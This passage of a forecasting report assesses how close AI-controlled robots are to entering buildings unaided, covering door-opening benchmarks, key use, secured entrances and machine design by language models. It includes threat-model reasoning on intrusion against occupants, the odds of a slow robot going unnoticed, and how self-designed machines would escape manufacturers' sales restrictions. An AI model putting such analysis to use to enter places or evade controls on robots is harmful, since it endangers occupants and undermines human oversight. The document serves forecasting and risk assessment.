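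The available results from outside the company are lower. π0.5, an earlier model in the same series as π0.7, completed just over a quarter of the RoboLab-120 tasks. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a finding by Stanford University's AI Index that robots still fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. Neither figure measures π0.7, and the tasks differ from those the company chose. But companies tend to publish tests that their robots do fairly well on, so π0.7's 60–80% is probably too high for an unfamiliar task that an outsider picks.

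### What robots do in practice

The survey by Rivière and Denain, published on 10 February 2026, gives a broader view. They graded how ready autonomous robots were for each of 14 tasks:

| Readiness | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Severe limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer; fitting small objects into holders; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
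| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot use | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse; inspecting things underwater |

All three navigation tasks are in the top two grades, but only one of the eleven other tasks is. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot crossing a room can be 10 cm off course without harm, whereas one reaching for a glass can't. This evidence suggests that a robot is more likely to reach a building and move around inside it than to operate whatever lies in between. However, most robots that carry people or goods through hospitals and airports work in buildings with fixed maps, and there are few tests in unfamiliar buildings.

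Rivière and Denain call the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks the main bottleneck, and warn readers not to assume a robot has it unless a demonstration explicitly shows it. Only laundry and tidying had good evidence of success in new homes. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but speed mattered less because they could work long hours. A robot intruding in an occupied home would not have that much time.

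Some of the grades may already be out of date. In February, neither of the robots surveyed for the rubbish task had taken a bag out of an indoor bin. Two months later, Ai and colleagues reported that π0.7 could take the bin from under a sink, remove the bag, fit a new one and put the bin back. It did not complete the whole task, because it did not carry the old bag outside. The skill was also in its training data.

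### Whether more data will be enough

In the first of two experiments on how data affects success, Ai and colleagues at Physical Intelligence trained eight versions of π0.7 to fold laundry. They used the best 30%, 50% or 80% of their recordings, or all of them, with and without the quality labels. Adding lower-quality recordings kept improving the robot when the training data included the labels, but could make it worse otherwise. This suggests that companies can use the large amounts of mediocre data that fleets would produce, but the test involved a familiar task and did not measure performance in new buildings.

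In the second experiment, removing a random fifth of the training data reduced π0.7's success on new tasks much less than removing the fifth with the most varied tasks. Variety therefore matters more than quantity, as Asimov's prices also suggest. However, the experiment varied the tasks in the data, not the buildings.

The most relevant result for new buildings comes from the older π0.5, which Rivière and Denain report learned to tidy using data from about 104 homes and did almost as well in new homes as a version trained in the test homes. If so, most of its remaining failures had little to do with unfamiliar homes, and recordings from another hundred homes would not have fixed them. This agrees with the scores for Gemini Robotics 1.5, which fell far less when things looked different than when the robot needed new movements.

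None of this gives a formula for predicting success at entry. Suppose failures fall as a power of the number of buildings N in the training data:

failure rate = c × N^(−α)

If a robot trained on 100 buildings fails 30% of the time, cutting the failure rate to 10% takes 900 buildings when α is 0.5, 3,900 when it is 0.3, and almost six million when it is 0.1. A company that already records in hundreds of homes could reach the first two figures in a few years, but is very unlikely to reach the third. Neither of Physical Intelligence's experiments measures α for buildings. Researchers could estimate it by training the same model on recordings from 10, 30, 100 and 300 buildings and testing each version in the same set of new ones.

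## Doors and other barriers in buildings

A closed door may be unlocked, locked with a key that the owner has given the robot, or secured against intruders. Most published research concerns unlocked doors, and a few demonstrations involve keys. People who want to keep a robot out will usually lock their doors, so results on unlocked doors are not enough for the forecast.

### What an ordinary door demands

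*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, Penco and colleagues, 2026) divides going through a door into the approach, the opening and the walk through. The robot has to stop within reach of the handle but out of the door's path. It then has to find the handle with a camera that moves with its body, grip the handle and turn it against a spring. Many doors also have a closer, a spring mechanism that shuts them automatically. The closer pushes the door into the robot's side as the robot tries to walk through without hitting the frame.

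Pulling is harder than it looks because the handle moves along an arc. If the handle is a distance r from the hinge, opening the door by an angle θ moves it

r sin θ towards the robot
r (1 − cos θ) sideways, towards the hinge

If a door's handle is 0.8 m from the hinge, opening the door 45° moves the handle 57 cm towards the robot and 23 cm sideways. A hand that pulls straight back soon pulls against the hinge instead of opening the door. The roboticist Benjie Holson explains in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that a robot must grip and twist hard, but tends to lose its grip if it pulls hard in any direction away from the handle's arc.

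The door also pulls back on the robot. To stay upright, a robot of mass m that pulls with force F on a handle at height h must shift its weight by about

F h / (m g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 35 kg humanoid pulling with 30 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 3 kg, at a height of 1 m would have to shift its weight by 9 cm, which is a large part of the length of its foot. When the latch releases, the force changes abruptly and the robot has to correct its balance at once. A robot on a wide wheeled base avoids most of this problem.

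### Doors that people program

The DARPA Robotics Challenge was an American defence research agency's contest for disaster-response robots. The course at its 2015 final included a door, rubble and stairs. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) competed, and Calvert's dissertation (2026) includes an account of the period by one of the institute's roboticists. People controlled the robot live, and many tasks were sequences of predefined movements. The operators could preview the next movement before the robot carried it out. The contest showed that a robot could physically do these tasks, but people did much of the thinking.

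IHMC's current robots need much less help once an expert has programmed them. The expert builds a behaviour out of small actions, such as placing the hand at a certain position relative to the door handle. The software arranges these actions in a tree, which can include a fallback for when one fails. For example, if the hand slips off the handle, the robot can return to an earlier step and try again. The finished behaviour runs on the robot's own computers, without markers on the door or cameras in the room.

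A humanoid that started within reach of a door pulled it open 32 times in a row in about five minutes. Another, which had to walk to the door first, opened a push door in all 11 attempts and a pull door in all 12. Each test used the same door throughout, and each attempt ended once the door was open. Even for the push door that was tested, 11 successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76% (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05).

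Walking through a door adds risk. In March 2024, IHMC's humanoid Nadia opened and walked through a push-bar door with a closer in 14 seconds, the laboratory's fastest time. In July it attempted three doors in succession, got through two, and fell after opening the third.

In another trial, a person interfered while Nadia was opening a door, and the robot retried five times before getting through. Ordinary software on the robot handled the interference without waiting for a frontier model, which makes the trial relevant to occupants who resist. However, someone determined to keep the robot out would probably do more than a researcher testing its reactions.

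An expert needs less than two hours of active work to get a new door behaviour to its first autonomous success. Calvert thinks a generally intelligent AI could conceivably take over the expert's role eventually, though he does not study this. The expert mostly writes a program, watches it fail and corrects it, which frontier models can already do in simpler settings. A model could also prepare behaviours for common kinds of door in advance, which the yardstick allows.

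### Doors that robots learn to open

Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, trained a humanoid to open doors entirely in simulation. Their network, DoorMan, sees the door only through a colour camera and relies on a pretrained controller for walking. Training had three stages:

1. A "teacher" network learned by trial and error, using information that only a simulator can supply, such as the door's exact position.
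2. A "student" network learned to copy the teacher from camera images and the robot's own joint measurements.
3. The student practised alone, with a reward mainly for completing the task.

In the first stage, the network tended to learn to avoid the handle, because it lost points when its early, clumsy grips strained the motors or risked a fall. The researchers solved this by saving snapshots of attempts that had got further and starting some new attempts from those snapshots. Without them, training failed. The final stage raised the student's simulated success rate from 50–70% to 81–86%, and the student learned to keep the handle in view without being taught to.

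DoorMan succeeded 83% of the time on real doors absent from its training. Success meant reaching a point 1 m beyond the door frame. People who had practiced remote control full-time for more than three months succeeded 80% of the time with the same robot and controller, and took longer than DoorMan. People with less than a day's practice succeeded 60% of the time.

This is close to the test suggested earlier, in which skilled operators would steer today's robots into unfamiliar buildings. It suggests that a commercial humanoid's body is good enough for most ordinary doors, and that software can already match a skilled operator at them. But the operators here often misjudged the force of the springs, which they couldn't feel through their equipment. Software that senses the robot's joints directly might do better, so an operator's failure in the suggested test wouldn't prove that the robot's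 body is inadequate.

In simulation, DoorMan opened 81–86% of unfamiliar doors after training with varied materials and lighting, but only 5–20% after training on plain grey doors. This supports the view that unfamiliar appearances are a fairly manageable problem. Unfamiliar mechanisms may be harder, since the real-world tests covered only push bars and lever-handled doors that the robot pushed or pulled. The robot also started 1 m from the door, roughly facing it. Calvert and colleagues point out that DoorMan's vision software ran on a separate computer, so the robot depended on a connection to it.

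In *Video2DoorTraversal*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a robot with wheels on its legs, which make it easier to balance. Their software built a simulated copy of a real door from a single video, and the robot practised on the copy. The robot got through five real push doors 97% of the time and took about 13 seconds. It succeeded 81% of the time on similar doors it had never seen. The 81% figure is the relevant one for the forecast, because filming a door beforehand counts as preparation.

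Tests of other robots leave out part of the task. In *DoorBot* (2025), a wheeled robot with two arms attempted 20 unfamiliar doors in eight university buildings, a wide variety for this research. But an attempt counted as a success once the door was open more than 45°, so the robot never had to go through the doorway. Calvert and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that learned to handle both push and pull doors but needed measurements of the doorway from an outside source.

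| Who or what controlled the robot | Doors | Success | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorMan | Unfamiliar; three kinds | 83% | Passing through |
| Skilled remote operators | The same doors | 80% | Passing through |
| Beginners at remote control | The same doors | 60% | Passing through |
| Network of Tang and colleagues | Five push doors, filmed beforehand | 97% | Passing through |
| Network of Tang and colleagues | Similar push doors, not filmed | 81% | Passing through |
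| IHMC's programmed behaviours | One push door and one pull door | 23 of 23 | Approaching and opening |
| IHMC's programmed behaviours | One pull door | 32 of 32 | Opening from within reach |

Robots currently seem to succeed with about four in five unfamiliar doors of a familiar kind. At 83% per door, a robot would get through three doors in a row 57% of the time (0.83³), unless it could recover from some of its failures.

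Holson's contest, announced in September 2025, uses harder doors. Entrants had to submit an uncut, real-time video of a robot working autonomously, and the robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. The bronze medal was for entering through a push door with a round knob, silver for a self-closing push door with a lever, and gold for a self-closing pull door with a lever. IHMC won bronze that October with a time of 18 seconds.

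In December, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) showed a robot completing the gold-medal door task, which requires keeping the door from closing while going through it. Holson had once programmed a robot to do this, but it took more than four minutes and needed a special doorstop. Harvey (2025), in *The Robot Olympics Are Here*, reports the company's statement that the robots in all its videos worked autonomously. However, a single success was enough for a medal, and the company's 52% success rate is an average across all its contest tasks, with no separate figure for doors. The result is therefore strong evidence that a robot can get through such a door in a staged demonstration, but only weak evidence that it can do so reliably.

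### A frontier model at the door

None of these robots used a frontier model to choose its movements. Huang and colleagues tested four frontier models on the RoboColiseum benchmark, which includes a simulated door. On the door task, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.86, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 0.81, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.68. Astra's door score was its best on any manipulation task in the benchmark.

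These scores give credit for unfinished attempts. If opening a door had four equal steps and a model always completed the first three, it would score 0.75 without opening a door. Each model tried each version of the task only once. The researchers don't describe the handle, how heavy the door was or whether it had a closer, so the task may have required little of the force and balance that make real doors hard to open. In a separate simulated trial, Astra controlled a robot's base, torso and arms and got the robot through a door, but the researchers don't say how many attempts this took.

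A self-closing door would be especially difficult for a frontier model controlling a robot directly, because the door can shut within seconds and Astra typically took about half a minute to produce its next movement on tabletop tasks. DoorMan chooses movements 50 times a second. The obvious solution is to let the frontier model call a network like DoorMan as a tool. The model would choose the door, bring the robot to within a metre of it, start the network, and then check which side of the door the robot was on. Astra can already follow short routes in simulated buildings, so this seems feasible with existing systems, at least for common types of unlocked door.

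### Stairs and clutter

Rescue robots also have to cross uneven ground and move things out of the way. On rough ground, Nadia uses its sensors to find flat patches and plans each footstep onto one. This works when the robot can see a firm place to step, but loose rubble may look firm and then move.

Sixteen days after falling at the third door, Nadia completed a longer run in a mock building. In under eight minutes, it entered through a push-bar door, searched several rooms, cleared a blocked doorway, went through more doors and moved furniture to reach a hidden object. This run came closer to a complete entry than the other door tests described here, but it was a staged demonstration that used behaviours the team had written.

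Stairs have been a standard task for rescue robots for more than a decade. At the DARPA contest's trials in 2013, NASA's software for its Valkyrie humanoid included templates for climbing stairs and ladders. A template supplies only the pattern of movement, so a person or program must still fit it to the particular stairs. Astra failed both of its attempts at simulated stairs, so it is too early to rely on a frontier model for this.

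A new event in Holson's second round, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, would combine several of these barriers at an ordinary home. The robot has to carry a rubbish bag through a door, down two or three steps or a ramp, and through a gate. Forecasters would learn more from success at several homes than from success at another single door.

Buildings can also cut a robot off from its frontier model. Calvert wants behaviours to run on the robot partly because thick concrete walls can block its connection. A robot that depends on a model in a data centre would then need enough software on board to carry on alone or go back to where it has a signal.

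### Using a key

Holson's original contest also included a task with a key. Someone drops a ring with at least two keys into the robot's hand, and the robot has to pick out the right key, line it up, insert it and turn it, without putting the keys down. Holson guessed at the time that robots were accurate to about 1–3 cm, which is far too coarse for a keyhole.

Physical Intelligence completed an easier version, in which the robot picked the key up from a table and could use both grippers. Holson still lists the one-handed version as unclaimed, but Physical Intelligence's result surprised him. He told Scientific American that a camera near the fingers can make up for the lack of force sensors, because it shows how far the rubber on the fingers bends. *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026), a brief news item, reports a Chinese company's claim that it beat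 Physical Intelligence's time with the key by 25%. If that is true, at least two companies have the skill.

Both results come from models trained on robot data. Frontier models are much further behind. Astra, for example, couldn't line up a network cable with its socket in simulation. Holson warns that Physical Intelligence's robots might fail if somebody changed the table or the lighting, and that each step towards working in more places seems to need about ten times as much data. The contest still made him more optimistic. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

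Using a key with permission is useful evidence, even though it is not entry against the occupants' will, because a robot that can turn a key can probably make many other small, precise movements.

### Secured entrances

None of the experiments above included an entrance built to keep people out. Calvert's acknowledgements list a research agreement labelled "Breaching", a military term for opening a way through an obstacle. That suggests official interest in the problem, but he reports results only for doors with ordinary handles, knobs and push bars.

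The missing evidence matters a lot for reliable entry. Suppose half of all buildings have an unlocked entrance, and a robot gets through 83% of those entrances but never through a secured one. It would enter about 42% of buildings, well short of the large majority that the yardstick requires. Even if it got through every unlocked entrance, it would enter only 50% of buildings.

Secured entrances are harder to open than ordinary doors mainly because they take more force, precision and time. Manufacturers design them to withstand a strong person, and light robots are weaker than a strong person. A 35 kg humanoid that can shift its weight by 15 cm can push or pull at a height of 1 m with only about 50 N, the weight of 5 kg, according to the balance formula above, unless it leans or braces itself. The wheeled robot in *DoorBot* is steadier, but each of its arms can carry only 5 kg. Heavier machines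 can exert far more force, but they cost more and have more trouble with stairs and narrow passages. A task that needs precision instead of force would be at or beyond the limit of what robots have demonstrated with keys.

People are more likely to notice a slow robot. If the chance of going unnoticed is 90% for each minute, a person who needs one minute goes unnoticed 90% of the time, but a robot that needs ten minutes goes unnoticed only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The yardstick doesn't require stealth, but occupants who notice a robot early have more time to stop it or call for help. A fire brigade's robot would need similar force and precision, but the people inside would want it to succeed, so rescue robots may get through secured entrances reliably before intruding ones do.

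## Machine design by language models

Commercial robots have the wrong bodies for some jobs. For example, the light humanoids in the door experiments can't push or pull very hard. A language model that could design machines would not be limited to the bodies that companies sell, but it would have to complete the design loop, which consists of specifying, drawing, simulating, making, assembling, testing and revising a machine. In 2026, frontier models can do much of the desk work in this loop, though with frequent errors, and people still do nearly all the physical work.

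| Step | What a frontier model can do alone | What still needs an engineer or a workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Turn a request into a list of figures to meet | Measuring real conditions; noticing what the request left out |
| Mechanism | Suggest and compare known mechanisms | Judging one that has no close precedent |
| Geometry | Write code for single parts | Catching wrong or missing features |
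| Load and motion simulation | Run standard simulations and react to the results | Confirming that the assumed loads and friction are realistic |
| Motors and materials | Shortlist parts and write the rules they must satisfy | Correcting the rules and measuring what catalogues omit |
| Manufacture | Prepare the files | Printers, machine tools and people to run them |
| Assembly | Write the instructions | Hands |
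| Testing | Plan the tests and interpret the results | Carrying them out |
| Revision | Change the files once the fault is clear | Finding the cause of an unexpected failure |

### From a tomato gripper to automatic loops

*How can LLMs transform the robotic design process?* (Stella, Della Santina and Hughes, 2023) describes a tomato-picking gripper that the three researchers designed in conversation with an early version of ChatGPT. EPFL, the Swiss university where two of them worked, announced it as the first robot designed by ChatGPT (*Researchers unveil first Chat-GPT-designed robot*).

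The researchers' conversation with ChatGPT began with the future challenges facing humanity and narrowed to crop harvesting. ChatGPT then suggested a gripper made of a soft material such as silicone, with a round or oval shape slightly larger than a tomato. It also suggested a common brand of robot motor and a pulley to connect the motor to the gripper, and provided some sample code. The researchers chose among the suggestions, improved the code, finished the drawings, built the gripper and tried it on tomatoes.

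ChatGPT therefore contributed ideas that an engineer might find in a textbook, and people made the decisions and corrected the errors. Stella and colleagues warned that this arrangement is risky when a suggestion comes from a field the engineer doesn't know, because the engineer may not recognise a mistake.

Later systems replaced much of the conversation with simulated tests. *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp, 2026) describes two of them, RoboMorph and LASeR. In both, a language model proposes robot bodies, software scores them, and the scores influence the next proposals. *RobotDesignGPT* (2026) automates robot design with models that handle images as well as text.

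In *Bridging Language and Physics*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar loop to continuum robots, which bend along their whole length like an elephant's trunk. They found that language models often produce physically invalid designs for such robots, so their software turns simulation results into written feedback for the model. People also give feedback.

In *VLMgineer* (2025), a model designs a tool for a robot arm together with the movements for using it. The researchers scored its designs in simulation against designs based on descriptions that people had five minutes to write, and against the arm's ordinary two-finger gripper.

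A simulator can test hundreds of designs in the time it takes to build one. However, designs chosen this way may work only in the simulator, so the sim-to-real gap affects new bodies as well as new skills.

### Requirements and mechanism

Designing a small fruit gripper involves every step of the loop but few parts. Suppose a farmer asks for one that picks up apples without bruising them. The first step is to turn the request into figures: apples of up to 0.2 kg and 60–80 mm across, an arm that accelerates upwards at up to 2 m/s², and a safety factor of 2, which makes the grip twice as strong as necessary. The friction coefficient between a rubber pad and an apple might be 0.5.

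If two fingers press on an apple from opposite sides, friction at the two pads has to support it. Each finger must press with a force of

N = S m (g + a) / (2μ) = 2 × 0.2 × (9.8 + 2) / (2 × 0.5) ≈ 5 newtons

Here S is the safety factor, m is the apple's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, a is the arm's acceleration, and μ is the friction coefficient.

A frontier model can easily do this calculation. Knowing what the request left out is harder. The apples may be wet, or the arm may knock the gripper against a crate. A model can list such possibilities, but somebody at the farm has to say which ones happen and measure the friction. Wilhelm and colleagues likewise argue that, for robots in general, some of the necessary information is specific to the machine and its use, so better reasoning alone can't supply it.

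For the mechanism, a model might suggest a suction cup, a soft scoop like the one for tomatoes, or a pair of hinged fingers. Suppose it suggests hinged fingers that measure 80 mm from pivot to pad, with gears that let one motor close both. Each finger has to turn about 14° to move its pad 20 mm, so that the gripper can hold a 60 mm apple and open to 100 mm, which leaves some room around the largest apples.

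### Writing the parts as code

Engineers draw parts with computer-aided design (CAD) software, which stores exact three-dimensional shapes. Many CAD programs accept commands as code, so a language model can write a part as a program. A good program is parametric, meaning its main dimensions are named values. If an engineer changes the length of a robot finger, for example, the rest of the part adjusts.

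*Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) tested 13 systems, each a model combined with agent software, on 100 tasks in the CAD program FreeCAD. The systems had to build a part from a written description in 30 tasks, build a part and then a modified version in another 30, and reconstruct a part from an engineering drawing in the remaining 40. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at 57%.

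The score combines the similarity of the shape to a reference part (g) with the accuracy of the named dimensions (s), both from 0 to 1:

score = 2gs / (g + s)

A part needs both accurate dimensions and an accurate shape to score highly. One task was a connector with 44 named dimensions. Three systems got all 44 right, but two of them had shape scores of only 0.265, so each of those two scored 42% overall.

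Opus 5.5 scored 85% on the drawing tasks, 22 points more than its predecessor, Opus 5. On the written tasks, it scored 51% for new parts and 40% for modified ones. The drawing tasks used different parts, so the gap may not be due to the drawings themselves. The lower scores are more relevant to robot design, because a model designing its own robot would have no finished drawings to copy.

The results were also uneven. About 30% of all attempts scored zero. These included nine of the 13 attempts at a flat plate with 86 named dimensions, though Fable 5.1 got the plate almost exactly right. On the connector, Opus 5 scored 100% and the newer Opus 5.5 only 62%. Each system tried each task once, so some of these differences could be luck.

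The scoring is strict in ways that may not matter in practice. A part whose volume is wrong by 1% gets no credit for volume, and a correct shape can lose marks because the system built it in a different order from the reference. On the other hand, every task involved a single part, and the scoring didn't check whether the part was strong enough or whether a workshop could make it.

Drafting parts is already fast and cheap. Astra took about 14 minutes per task and cost about $3, so it could draft 30 parts in about seven hours for less than $100. Accuracy is the larger problem for a whole robot. If a model gets each part right 95% of the time, all 30 are right only 21% of the time (0.95³⁰), so a person or another system has to check them.

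### Parts that look right and fail

A picture of a part shows its surface but not how it will behave under load. Suppose the gripper's fingers are plastic bars of length L = 80 mm and width b = 15 mm. When a force F presses on the end of a bar of thickness t, the greatest stress in the bar and the distance its tip bends are

stress = 6 F L / (b t²)
bending = 4 F L³ / (E b t³)

where E is the stiffness of the plastic, about 2,000 megapascals (MPa). For a force of 5 newtons, two possible thicknesses give these results:

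| Finger thickness | Greatest stress | Bending at the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 6 mm | 4.4 MPa | 1.6 mm |
| 3 mm | 17.8 MPa | 12.6 mm |

The thinner finger probably wouldn't break, but it would bend so far that the gripper might drop the apple. The two versions would look almost the same in a rendered image.

A part may also be impossible to make or assemble. A milling cutter can't reach a closed cavity, and a screw can't be tightened if there is no room for a screwdriver. According to a post about *BenchCAD* (2026), a benchmark of 17,900 parts, frontier models usually get the outline roughly right but lose engineering details such as threads, rounded edges and draft angles, the slight tapers that let a moulded part slide out of its mould. Stress concentrates at inside corners that aren't rounded, and a crack can start there.

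*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) measured how often such problems occur. Eight models each wrote programs for 300 parts. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 ran and produced a valid solid, but 58% of those solids broke a stated requirement or a basic manufacturing limit. The manufacturing limits required walls at least 1 mm thick, holes at least 2 mm wide, and holes no deeper than eight times their width. A 3 mm pivot hole through the 15 mm width of the thicker finger would pass, because it is five times as deep as it is wide and leaves 1.5 mm of plastic on each side.

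The researchers then simulated loads on the suitable parts. One program had tied the base of a cone and a circle of bolt holes to the wrong dimension. The part still rebuilt at every size, but at the smallest size its stress was three times that of the reference part. An engineer who checked only the original size could easily have missed the error.

The table shows the best result in each test. The first three rows are average scores, with partial credit, from the tests by Chen, Xia and Mao. The other rows are pass rates from Singh and colleagues.

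| Test | Number | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part from an engineering drawing | 40 tasks | 85% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Part from a written description | 30 tasks | 55% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Part from a description, then a modified version | 30 tasks | 44% | GPT-6 Astra |
| New part that meets requirements and manufacturing limits | 300 tasks | 30% | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Change to an existing part | 300 tasks | 72% | Gemini 3 Flash |
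| Same response to load as the reference part | 257 comparisons | 46% | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Joint between two parts, with the correct motion | 120 tasks | 16% | Gemini 3 Flash |

The pass rates probably understate what the best models can do now. Singh and colleagues used older models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and allowed one answer with no chance to test and correct it. An agent can run its program, read the error and try again. In *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (2026), for example, models had up to four rounds to correct a part using automatic feedback. The load test also required a match with the reference part, so a stronger part could fail.

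The joint results are a more serious concern for robots because robots consist largely of parts that move against each other. The models usually found roughly the right region of each part but not the exact faces or edges that should meet. Designing the gripper's two geared fingers would require this skill. *CAD-bench* tests this skill directly with 17 tasks that range from simple solids to screw threads that must fit together and working sets of gears.

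It is less clear how well models can change an existing part, which every revision requires. The *BenchCAD* post calls editing their weakest skill, but in *CADEngBench* they were far better at editing parts than at creating them. The results may differ because some edits are harder than others. Singh and colleagues found that complex edits remained difficult. Making a robot's finger thicker is a simple edit, but changing how it moves affects several parts at once.

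### Choosing motors and materials

Each finger needs a torque of 0.4 newton-metres (N m) to press with 5 newtons at 80 mm from the pivot. Two fingers need 0.8 N m, and if the gears lose a fifth of the motor's torque, the motor must supply 1 N m. A cheap motor with a listed maximum of 1.2 N m may be inadequate, because the maximum is usually what the motor can exert briefly before it stalls. A motor that holds an apple near this limit for long will overheat, so the gripper needs one that can supply 1 N m continuously.

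GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake when Wilhelm and colleagues asked it to choose the parts for a small four-rotor drone and a wheeled robot that follows a line. From catalogues of real components and a list of requirements, it produced 15 designs for each robot. None of the 30 could be shown to work. Twenty-three broke at least one engineering rule, such as a limit on motor power, and the other seven lacked the data needed to check them. Many of the drone motors it chose had no listed continuous power.

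The researchers had more success when GPT-5.5 wrote the engineering rules instead of choosing the parts. An engineer reviewed and corrected the rules over several rounds, and a conventional solver then searched the catalogue for the best combinations. The wheeled robot had more than 20 trillion possible combinations, too many for a person or a language model to compare one by one.

The engineer's corrections had a large effect. Of the 43 best wheeled-robot designs under an early version of the rules, 19 broke the final rules and the other 24 performed worse than the final designs. For the apple gripper, the equivalent mistake would be a rule that compares the required torque with the motor's maximum torque instead of its continuous torque, which would make the solver pick a motor that overheats.

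However, breaking the final rules doesn't prove that a robot would fail. The researchers also solved the problem with rules that an expert had written independently. Of the 69 best designs under the expert's rules, only 29 clearly satisfied the rules that GPT-5.5 had helped to write. The two sets of rules differed mainly on whether the robot could use all of the battery's listed energy or only part of it. Settling this requires measuring a real battery.

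GPT-5.5 also had no solver when it chose the parts directly. A frontier model working as an agent could write the rules, run a solver and compare the results itself, so the score of zero out of 30 is weak evidence of what such an agent could achieve. The agent would still lack the engineer's measurements.

### Making, assembling and testing

A 3D printer could make the fingers from the model's files in a few hours, but somebody still has to load the plastic, then remove and clean the parts. The printer's settings also matter, because printed plastic splits more easily between layers than across them. A finger printed standing up has layers across its length, so bending pulls them apart. The same shape printed lying on its side is stronger.

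A person would then fit the pivot pins, gears, pads and motor. If a printed hole is slightly too small, the person can drill it out in a minute and may not mention it. A model that received only the finished gripper would have no evidence that its drawing was wrong, so the next copy would have the same fault. Robots might eventually do the assembly, as Gajewski predicts, but frontier models controlling robot arms still struggle to line up some plugs and sockets.

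Suppose the gripper works well on dry apples but drops some wet ones. If water halves the friction coefficient to 0.25, each finger must press with 4.7 newtons to hold the heaviest apple, so the 5 newtons it was designed for leave almost no safety margin. Doubling the force would restore the margin, but it would also double the torque, the stress in the fingers and how far they bend, and it may bruise the fruit. A better repair might be to curve the fingertips under the apple so that they support its weight, as the tomato gripper's rounded shape suggests. To find this repair, the designer has to reconsider the mechanism rather than only adjust the force.

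### Learning from a failed attempt

*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer et al., 2025) tested whether models can find this kind of solution by trial. In its 51 tasks, a model controls a simulated robot arm to build structures from 4 cm cubes and must work out for itself how to make them stand. The models received the exact position of every cube and could use ready-made commands such as "pick and place", so handling the cubes was a fairly small part of the problem.

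The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one version of the test, the model had three attempts at each task and wrote notes on what it had learned from each attempt. With these notes, the models solved over 90% of the easy tasks, which mostly required stacking cubes in the right order. The best model solved only two of the 27 hard tasks.

One hard task is to build a T from three cubes, with two side by side on top of one. If the cubes all face the same way, the centre of each upper cube is 2 cm from the middle of the base, exactly above its edge, so the first upper cube placed tends to fall. Turning the base by 45° solves this because its corners then reach 2.8 cm from the middle (2 × √2), which is 0.8 cm beyond the centre of each upper cube.

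Opus 4.6 kept placing the cubes in the obvious way. After the third attempt, it concluded in its notes that the gripper could hold only one cube at a time, so it could place at most two of the three cubes. *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, by Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, describes other wrong diagnoses. When asked to place two cubes in mid-air, the model guessed that there was an invisible support underneath, although its first attempt had shown that there was none. The solution was to stack the cubes and lift them together. In a packing task, the model blamed the accuracy of the robot's commands but never tested that explanation.

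This matters for revision because a designer who misdiagnoses a failure will build the wrong second prototype. That wastes a few minutes in simulation but can waste weeks and materials in a workshop. Ghugare and colleagues think the main problem is that the models explored too little, always doing what seemed most likely to succeed immediately instead of trying something to learn from it.

The results may not hold for newer models, since all three tested models predate Astra and Opus 5.5. Each model also ran only once per task, and three attempts leave little room for experiments. An engineer could supply the missing idea in a sentence, as the human coach did for the robot at the air fryer, so the results are mainly evidence against a model's ability to design machines without help.

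### Buying a robot or designing one

Design may matter very little for most of the forecast, because the first three grades of the yardstick allow any robot on sale. The door experiments suggest that a commercial humanoid's body is already good enough for most ordinary doors. A new humanoid would also need its own controller, and the models in Anthropic's July study couldn't train a controller that made even an existing humanoid stand up.

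Design lets a robot's builder decide which hardware limits to accept, but it doesn't remove them. The opposite argument is that it does remove the limits that make some entrances too hard for today's robots, because a designer can choose a steadier base, a larger battery or a hand that suits the task. But a language model chooses from the same catalogues of motors and batteries as everyone else, and a stronger arm needs bigger motors, which are heavier and drain the battery faster. Fundamentally better motors or artificial skin would need the slow physical research described earlier.

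A cheaper option is to buy a robot and design only the part it lacks. The apple gripper, for example, would go on an arm that somebody else had made. This approach suits frontier models because the part is small, a workshop can make it quickly, and most of the machine has already been tested. It could help a system reach the second or third grade sooner, but it should not count towards the fourth, because the system would have designed only a small fraction of the machine.

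Machine design could matter more for attempts to control who gets capable robots. A manufacturer can refuse to sell to someone or restrict what outside software may do with its robots. Those safeguards don't apply to a machine that a model designs from ordinary motors, printed parts and a small computer. However, suppliers could notice unusual orders, and anyone able to build such a machine could probably modify a commercial one.

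Building and testing prototypes will probably determine how long the fourth grade takes. If each prototype takes two weeks to order, make, assemble and test, ten prototypes take 20 weeks, even if the model revises each design in an hour. A frontier model with better judgement would save time mainly by needing fewer prototypes. A wheeled robot with one arm, built from catalogue parts, would need far fewer than a humanoid because it is easier to balance and has fewer joints. The first model-designed machine to enter a building unaided is therefore likely to be wheeled rather than humanoid, and it may be unable to enter many buildings because of stairs.

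## Robot bodies, reliability and supply

A system that doesn't design its own robot has to use one that somebody already makes. Most weaknesses of the robots on sale limit how long they can keep working more than whether they can get into a building.

### Strength, hands and touch

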